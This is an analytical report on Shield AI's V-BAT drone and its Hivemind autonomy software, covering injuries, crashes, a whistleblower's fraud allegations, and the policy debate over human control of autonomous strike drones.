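That same month, two Shahed attack drones destroyed a hangar in Kyiv where 30 Shield AI employees had been working two weeks earlier. Nobody was hurt. Mathews reviewed a photograph and video of the wreckage. James Lythgoe, who runs the company's Ukrainian operations, had moved the team because he was worried about the attention the V-BAT was attracting. He said the company had been advised that Russia was "very aware of a new capability on the battlefield". Russia may well have been aiming at Shield AI,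 but the damage alone can't confirm that.

Ukraine's interest in buying the V-BAT is better evidence of its opinion of the drone than the "extremely positive" feedback that Shield AI relayed to Janes. In 2024 Ukraine asked for more than 200 V-BATs, according to Somerville. By December 2025 the company had sent just over 16, most of them paid for by European allies. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that Ukraine was unhappy with the drone. Somerville reported that the United States or NATO would have to pay for the aircraft, and an adviser to President Zelensky told her that buying from abroad was "not the priority". In August 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry named Shield AI a verified business partner, which allowed it to compete for state contracts.

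### The propeller injuries

In April 2024 a V-BAT tipped over during a US Navy test. A service member rushed to catch it, grabbed the propeller and lost the tips of three fingers. Mathews obtained a summary of the Navy's investigation through a records request. Much of it is redacted, but the Navy found that Shield AI's preflight briefing did not give sufficient instructions for emergencies and that its training for a tip-over included no practical exercises. It took 45 minutes to reach the emergency services because of poor phone or radio signal. Shield AI says a qualified employee gave first aid and started ground transport immediately.

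The accident involved both the airframe and the procedures around it. The V-BAT is tall and stands on its tail, so it can fall over, and the propeller was within reach of anyone who tried to catch it. The visible findings do not list the autonomy software as a cause. The military grounded the V-BAT for two weeks, and Shield AI attributes a $100 million revenue shortfall to the resulting contract delays. The company put a warning on the duct, required hands-on training and later introduced a way to launch and land the aircraft without anyone's help.

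A year after the accident, Tseng told Forbes that the V-BAT had "a perfect record of no injuries when following trained procedures", a remark quoted in eWeek's *Shield AI’s $12.7B Rise Faces Questions Over Drone Crashes, Severed Fingers*. This defence is weak because the Navy had found fault with the training.

On 12 May 2026 a V-BAT propeller severed two fingers of a Romanian Navy official and fractured a third. She was on a boat off Texas for a Shield AI training exercise. Romania's defence ministry confirmed the injury to Reuters, which published Jeans's investigation, *Drone crashes and severed fingers*, on 5 June. Shield AI said the injury resulted from "a violation of established safety procedures, not from a product defect", but did not identify the violation. The ministry said its own investigation was still under way and it was too early to assign fault. Neither explained why her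 hand was near the propeller of an aircraft that could by then launch and land unassisted.

### Crashes, the near miss and the flight pause

Jeans drew on interviews with 21 former employees, industry executives and investors, and on company presentations and legal filings. Two people with knowledge of the matter told him that crashes in testing or training had destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in Shield AI's internal fleet over 18 months. One V-BAT crash-landed on a runway at a NATO-led event in Portugal in September 2025; Jeans saw two videos of it. In February 2026 the company paused flights for several weeks to investigate a series of crashes. One of those crashes had started a grass fire in Texas that burned more than 40 acres, according to fire records and emergency crews.

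The incident that most clearly suggests a software fault happened in July 2025, when Shield AI was testing a new system meant to let V-BATs detect and avoid other aircraft. Two employees flew a Cessna near the drone, which failed to detect them, and they had to steer away to avoid a possible collision, according to two people who spoke to Jeans. One employee's young son was also on board. The fault could have been in the sensor, the recognition software or both, and Jeans does not specify whether the system was part of Hivemind. The test plan also put people close to a drone with an unproven safety system, and taking a child along made the consequences of a failure worse.

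Shield AI has not published the causes of the other crashes, so it is harder to tell whether they came from the aircraft or from Hivemind. An engine failure, or a loss of control while tipping from hover into level flight, would suggest a problem with the airframe or its autopilot. Flying into high ground after a navigation error would suggest a problem with Hivemind. The distinction matters for the X-BAT, the company's planned jet, because it is expected to use the V-BAT's flight controls.

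Shield AI did not comment on the losses in its internal fleet. It told Reuters that customers had experienced only 10 "operational mishaps" since early 2025, that such mishaps are common for this kind of drone, and that the V-BAT had flown 18,000 hours since 2019.

The company's figures and the Reuters figure can all be correct. DroneXL, a trade site, points out that a narrow definition of a customer mishap can exclude any accident on Shield AI's own test ranges. The company also operates most of the V-BATs that the US military uses, and it has not made clear whether accidents on those flights count as customer mishaps. It also has not defined a mishap, which could be anything from a hard landing to a destroyed aircraft.

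These figures can't give a valid accident rate, because the 18,000 flight hours go back to 2019, two years before Shield AI owned the aircraft, while the accidents cover only about the last 18 months. The hours also include older versions of the V-BAT. Dividing the hours by the 10 customer mishaps gives one for every 1,800 hours, and including the 50 internal losses gives one for every 300. Accidents would look more frequent in both calculations if only recent hours were counted, but Shield AI has not published that number.

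Losing a quarter of a fleet in 18 months is still a lot, even for test aircraft, which engineers fly in riskier conditions than customers do. At the usual sale price, 50 V-BATs would cost about $50 million. An aircraft can navigate well without GPS and still have an unreliable engine or autopilot, so the losses don't contradict the Ukrainian jamming results, but they do raise doubts about how often a customer can expect to get the aircraft back.

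### The whistleblower's allegations

Jacob Miller, a former product manager at Shield AI, served on its Mishap Review Board, which oversees investigations of crashes and injuries. He alleges that the company removed him from the board after he complained about aircraft safety (Claims Journal, 2026). In May 2026 he filed a whistleblower complaint with the Labor Department's Office of Administrative Law Judges. He also sued the company and a senior director in federal court in Texas on 28 May (Brewer, 2026, *Shield AI Worker Alleges Data Fraud, 'Sexual Violence' By Exec*). His allegations in the lawsuit include sexual harassment, fraud and retaliation.

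In a complaint that Jeans reviewed, Miller alleges that Shield AI told the Greek military during a test that a V-BAT was flying autonomously when a person was piloting it. He also alleges that the company falsified or removed data in its internal mishap reports. Miller says the altered data helped win contracts with the US Naval Air Systems Command, Greece, Japan, Norway, Taiwan and Ukraine. Ukraine declined to comment to Reuters, and the others did not respond.

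If the Greek claim is true, Shield AI misled a customer about the capability it was selling. That would not prove that Hivemind had failed, because a crew might take manual control for many reasons. Flight logs should show whether a person or the software was giving the commands. The allegation about mishap reports bears on the V-BAT's reliability, but it does not undermine the June 2024 jamming results, which Ukrainian testers and a Ukrainian military document support.

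The lawsuit also gives a different account of what appears to be the Cessna incident. It describes the July 2025 flight as unauthorised and alleges that the evasive manoeuvre injured the child, and that the company refused to report it and later promoted the pilot. Jeans's sources described the flight as part of the test, and his report does not mention an injury.

Shield AI told Reuters it could not comment on ongoing litigation, but believed Miller's claims "lack merit" and would defend itself vigorously. Both cases were at an early stage as of the latest reports, in June 2026. At least two other employees who raised safety concerns have left or lost their jobs, according to Jeans's sources. A law firm that Shield AI hired in 2025 looked into air safety and workplace complaints, but Reuters could not determine what it found.

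The allegations have not stopped sales. Romania kept its $30 million contract after the May injury. Poland bought V-BATs for its navy later in June (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland buys V-BAT drones to boost Baltic Sea naval operations*), and Greece ordered more in November.

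## Attack drones, uncrewed fighters and the dispute over human control (2024 to 2026)

In 2026 Shield AI began putting Hivemind on aircraft built to attack. Until then its best-known combat work was the V-BAT's scouting in Ukraine. In CSIS's *Shield AI’s Ryan Tseng on Building an Autonomous Future for the DOD* (2025), Tseng had already said he wanted AI on "every vehicle or weapon in the arsenal".

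### The new aircraft

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. Singsit (2026) reported in *Shield AI joins USAF CCA programme as mission autonomy provider* that Shield AI joined the programme in February 2026 as a supplier of mission autonomy. Mission autonomy is software that works out how to carry out a task, such as where to patrol or how to approach another aircraft. Hivemind's aircraft in the programme is the YFQ-44A, made by Anduril, another US defence company. In a May 2026 release carried by ASDNews, Shield AI cited the YFQ-44A as an example of Hivemind's "proven use", but did not describe any flight or explain how a fighter pilot would authorise the uncrewed jet to fire.

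The main news in that release was a contract to supply Hivemind for LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone that the Pentagon wants in large numbers. The Pentagon's research and engineering office had picked the software to let groups of these drones coordinate, change route and respond to events together. Shield AI planned a demonstration for autumn 2026 in which one operator would command a swarm.

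According to the release, humans "remain in control of strike decisions" while the software handles navigation, coordination and execution. The next paragraph says Hivemind lets aircraft "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention". Both statements can be true if the second refers only to flying, but the company doesn't say whether it does. A month later, Shield AI (2026) worded the claim more carefully, saying that aircraft act "within operator-defined parameters under established command authority". Those parameters could be a single approved target or a whole map area.

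The June wording comes from an announcement about tests in Segovia, Spain, with the European manufacturer Destinus. Its Hornet drone flew a mission designed for the Ruta, a low-cost jet-powered strike drone. The Hornet followed the terrain, received new target information in flight and made its final manoeuvre "on operator command". This is the clearest public description of who triggers an attack by a Hivemind aircraft, and the operator needs a working radio link to give the command. The two companies plan to move the software to the Ruta in Ukraine, where several Rutas would work with a V-BAT.

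Shield AI is also building its own fighter, the X-BAT, which it unveiled in October 2025. Like the V-BAT, it stands on its tail to take off, but it has a fighter engine with a nozzle that steers the thrust. The Navy wants long-range strike aircraft that can operate from ships and islands without a runway. It announced $50 million for the X-BAT in August 2026 and added $150 million in October. Shield AI matched both sums, bringing the total to $400 million, according to Naval Today's *US Navy allocates $150M to advance X-BAT VTOL fighter* (2026).

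Shield AI plans for Hivemind to fly the X-BAT, but the aircraft had not left the ground by early December. In October, *Shield AI expects to fly its unmanned fighter jet within months* (Williams, 2026) reported that a flight was close. In November, Aviation Week's *Shield AI’s X-Bat Moves Toward First Flight* reported that the company still planned one before the end of the year. *X-BAT VTOL “Fighter” Drone Nears First Flight* (Newdick and Seck, 2026) then reported that engineers were running the engine in Kansas and that tethered tests would come before untethered ones. The company now expects untethered flight in February or March 2027 and early operational use in 2029.

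Brandon Tseng told Newdick and Seck that the X-BAT's operators would need less training than pilots because using it "should be as simple as literally pushing a button". He did not say whether the button would start a patrol or approve a missile shot.

### The 75% hit rate

In June 2026 Shield AI's Ryan Tseng said that munitions using Hivemind hit their targets at least 75% of the time in real conflicts, according to Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*. The figure is based on company data from Ukraine on loitering munitions, which are drones that can circle over an area before diving on a target. Tseng compared it with a hit rate below 5% for GPS-guided munitions under jamming.

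Shield AI has not named the munitions or published the number of shots. A 75% hit rate from 20 shots would be consistent with a true rate of about 50% to 90%, while the same result from 200 shots would narrow the range to roughly 69% to 81%. The hit rate also depends on which shots the company counts. If a unit launches 100 drones, 40 crash or are lost to air defences on the way, and 45 of the remaining 60 hit, the rate is 75% of the drones that arrived but 45% of those launched.

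Tseng's comparison figure is low but not far from other reports. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2024) put the success rate of the $160,000 GPS-guided Excalibur artillery shell below 10% under Russian jamming. Ukraine stopped using some Western guided weapons because of jamming, according to confidential Ukrainian assessments described in a Washington Post report republished by the Sun Journal.

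But a jammed GPS shell is easy to beat, and other drones with autonomous guidance would be a fairer comparison. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation raises a Ukrainian drone's success rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The 75% figure is therefore believable, but other autonomous drones seem to do about as well as Hivemind.

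Success rates can also fall as the enemy adapts. The Ukrainian company Fire Point says its FP-1 attack drone started with a success rate of around 70%, and Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* describes a long, steep decline after that. A hit rate also doesn't include who chose the targets or how often a drone hit something nobody should have attacked.

### When the radio link fails

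If an attack drone loses its radio link with half an hour of flight left, nobody can approve or cancel its attack. What the drone does next depends on the kind of control its designers gave the operator.

If a person must approve each strike, a drone that loses its communications link may attack only a target that somebody had already approved. If nobody had approved one, the drone has to circle, turn back or come down somewhere harmless, and the military loses the chance to strike.

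If a person can only stop a strike, the drone chooses a target and attacks unless it receives an order to cancel. If the radio link fails, that order cannot reach the drone, and the attack goes ahead unless the designers have programmed the drone to cancel when it loses contact.

If a person only sets the mission, such as destroying any radar in a given area before noon, the drone carries on as before when it loses its communications link. It searches for, selects and attacks targets with no human judgement after launch.

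Many drones in Ukraine use a narrower kind of autonomy. The operator picks a target on a screen, and the drone keeps homing in on it if jamming cuts the link. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes such drones as unable to tell targets apart without a person. At an assumed 50 metres per second, a drone that loses contact one kilometre from its target reaches it about 20 seconds later, while one that loses contact half an hour away flies another 90 kilometres. Although a person may have approved both attacks, in half an hour a missile launcher can drive away and a bus can park in its place.

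Shield AI has not published what a LUCAS drone would do in this situation. Its statement that humans control strike decisions would be true of the first arrangement, and arguably of the third if setting the mission counts as making the strike decision.

### What the Pentagon requires

The Pentagon's policy, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them.

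The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can vary with the weapon and the situation. It doesn't require a person to approve every strike. When the policy was released, the Pentagon said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The original 2012 version required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft to make sure that, if communications were lost, the weapon would not attack targets an operator hadn't already selected.

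On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy had never had a fixed revision cycle before. One aim, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear from public reporting whether the Pentagon has issued a new text.

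Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum, warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He wrote that the existing procedures check that a weapon works as intended, stays within a geographical area and allows an operator to end its use.

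An incident Ryan Tseng described in a CSIS interview shows why such checks matter and why companies want faster ones. When Shield AI brought the V-BAT back to Ukraine in 2024, its engineers expected GPS to fail at about 200 feet, but it failed at about two. The aircraft flew 60 kilometres in the wrong direction before the team found it and landed it in a sunflower field. The team changed the software within 24 hours, and the next mission succeeded. A year-long approval process would have kept the V-BAT out of the war. But an armed drone with permission to attack inside a map area could have misjudged where that area was in the same way.

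### Who should decide to fire

After his 2024 flight in the X-62A, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, told the Associated Press that he would trust such AI to decide whether to launch weapons in war. He has kept this general view since leaving office. At a July 2026 discussion covered in Military Times' *‘Let the AI do it’* (2026), he said machines can sometimes outperform human operators.

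Kendall may be right about manoeuvring, where a computer reacts faster than a pilot. But his flight was weak evidence about whether software can be trusted to decide when to fire, because the software did not have to tell an enemy aircraft from an airliner. His argument is more convincing for air combat, where there may be few civilians nearby, than for a drone searching a town.

Shield AI's founders take a different position from Kendall. In *Shield AI's Founder on Death, Drones in Ukraine, and the AI Weapon* (MacColl, 2024), Brandon Tseng said of lethal force, "That is a human decision and it will always be a human decision." Asked what would happen if the US military changed its mind, he called that "a crazy hypothetical". In Masters of Scale's *AI warfare and the race for a million-drone army* (2026), he called the use of lethal force "100% a human decision" and said this was the policy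 of the company, the Pentagon and NATO.

That overstates the Pentagon's policy, which allows autonomous weapons after review. Shield AI (2023) had described the policy more accurately, quoting the directive's standard of "appropriate" human judgement and saying the company built its products accordingly.

Tseng's principle hasn't changed, but in the 2026 interview he explained more about how it might work. He said that once a person has decided, the system helps carry out the commander's intent, and that it will not make such decisions "if humans have not allowed them to do so". A commander could therefore allow a drone to choose among targets later. Such a drone would be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definitions, even though a person made the initial decision.

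### Accountability and civilian harm

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, called on states to ban autonomous weapons that target human beings or whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the type of target and on the area and length of the attack, no use where civilians are present, and a human able to intervene. A one-way drone that searches empty sea for warships might meet some of these conditions, but a drone hunting soldiers in a city would not. A drone that lost its link would also fail the requirement that a human be able to intervene.

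Human Rights Watch is most concerned with accountability. In *Mind the Gap*, a 2015 report with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, it argued that an operator may not be criminally responsible for an attack they did not intend and could not foresee. Commanders are usually responsible for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about, but a machine cannot commit a crime or be punished. Victims would also struggle to sue the manufacturer, partly because US law protects military contractors.

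Supporters of these weapons reply that the commander who launches one is responsible for what it does. This argument is strongest when the commander knows how the weapon is likely to behave. For Hivemind, knowing this would require its recognition error rates, which Shield AI has not published.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups that Human Rights Watch helped to found, wants a treaty that guarantees meaningful human control. It defines this as a person understanding the weapon and the situation well enough to make a real judgement, and having time to act on it. The coalition also objects to machines reducing people to data and then killing them, which better accuracy would not change.

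Brandon Tseng argues that autonomy will make war more precise and less destructive. That could be true where it replaces an inaccurate artillery barrage. But he also told Masters of Scale that, in his experience, the military called off 25 Predator drone strikes for every one it carried out, because of doubts about civilians or about who was inside a building. If that figure is roughly right, much of the protection came from people stopping attacks, which they can't do once a drone is out of contact.

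These three organisations object to autonomous weapons in general, not to Hivemind specifically. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, a scholarly study of human control, also deals with a whole class of weapons. The main criticism of Shield AI's own products comes from former employees and Reuters, and concerns crashes, injuries and honesty with customers. Jacob Miller's allegation that the company altered mishap data is relevant to both kinds of criticism. If he is right, investigators could not rely on the company's records to find out why a weapon had gone wrong.

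### Jamming and the speed of approval

Shield AI's practical argument for autonomy is based on jamming. Brandon Tseng told Taylor (2026), in *Shield AI president*, that perhaps 99% of military systems fail without GPS and communications, and that AI pilots solve this problem. He gave no data for the figure, but Ukraine's experience supports the general point.

Jamming makes autonomous navigation necessary, but the software doesn't also have to choose what to attack. In August 2024, the V-BAT navigated through jamming, and Ukrainian soldiers then decided to fire. An attack drone can similarly navigate through jamming to strike a bridge or depot that a person selected before launch.

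The argument is stronger for a mobile target, such as a missile launcher that the drone finds only after losing contact. A relay aircraft may restore the link long enough for a person to look at the target. If it can't, the military must either give up the shot or let the software choose. Critics accept losing the shot to keep human control, while supporters reply that an enemy may not accept the same limit.

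Even with a good link, approval can become a formality. Critics at a September 2026 hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The problem grows with the size of the swarm. Tseng told Taylor that he expects swarms of 20 to 100 aircraft to be normal within five years. If 100 drones each found a target within ten minutes, one operator would have six seconds per decision. In 2024 Tseng told MacColl that one person could command a million drones. If only 1% of them needed a decision in the same hour, the operator would have about a third of a second per decision.

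A person could approve a group of targets, such as a column of tanks, instead of each drone's attack. That saves time, but the software must recognise which targets belong to the group. A commander could also limit how many armed drones one operator controls, although swarms would then save less labour than intended.

In July 2026, three members of the US House of Representatives, from both parties, introduced a bill to keep the final decision on lethal force with humans, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The bill would go further than the 2023 directive, but requiring a human to decide doesn't by itself give that person enough time or information to refuse.

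### The Geneva talks

In November 2026 governments meeting in Geneva decided to begin drafting international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts had discussed the subject there since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The United States and Russia have resisted making any rules legally binding, while many other governments want a treaty.

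The drafters also have to define what they are regulating. International talks have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

Rules on human control could be hard to draft for software like Hivemind, because the same drone could wait for approval on one mission and choose its own targets on the next. This would take only a change of software settings, which an inspector could not see from outside the drone.
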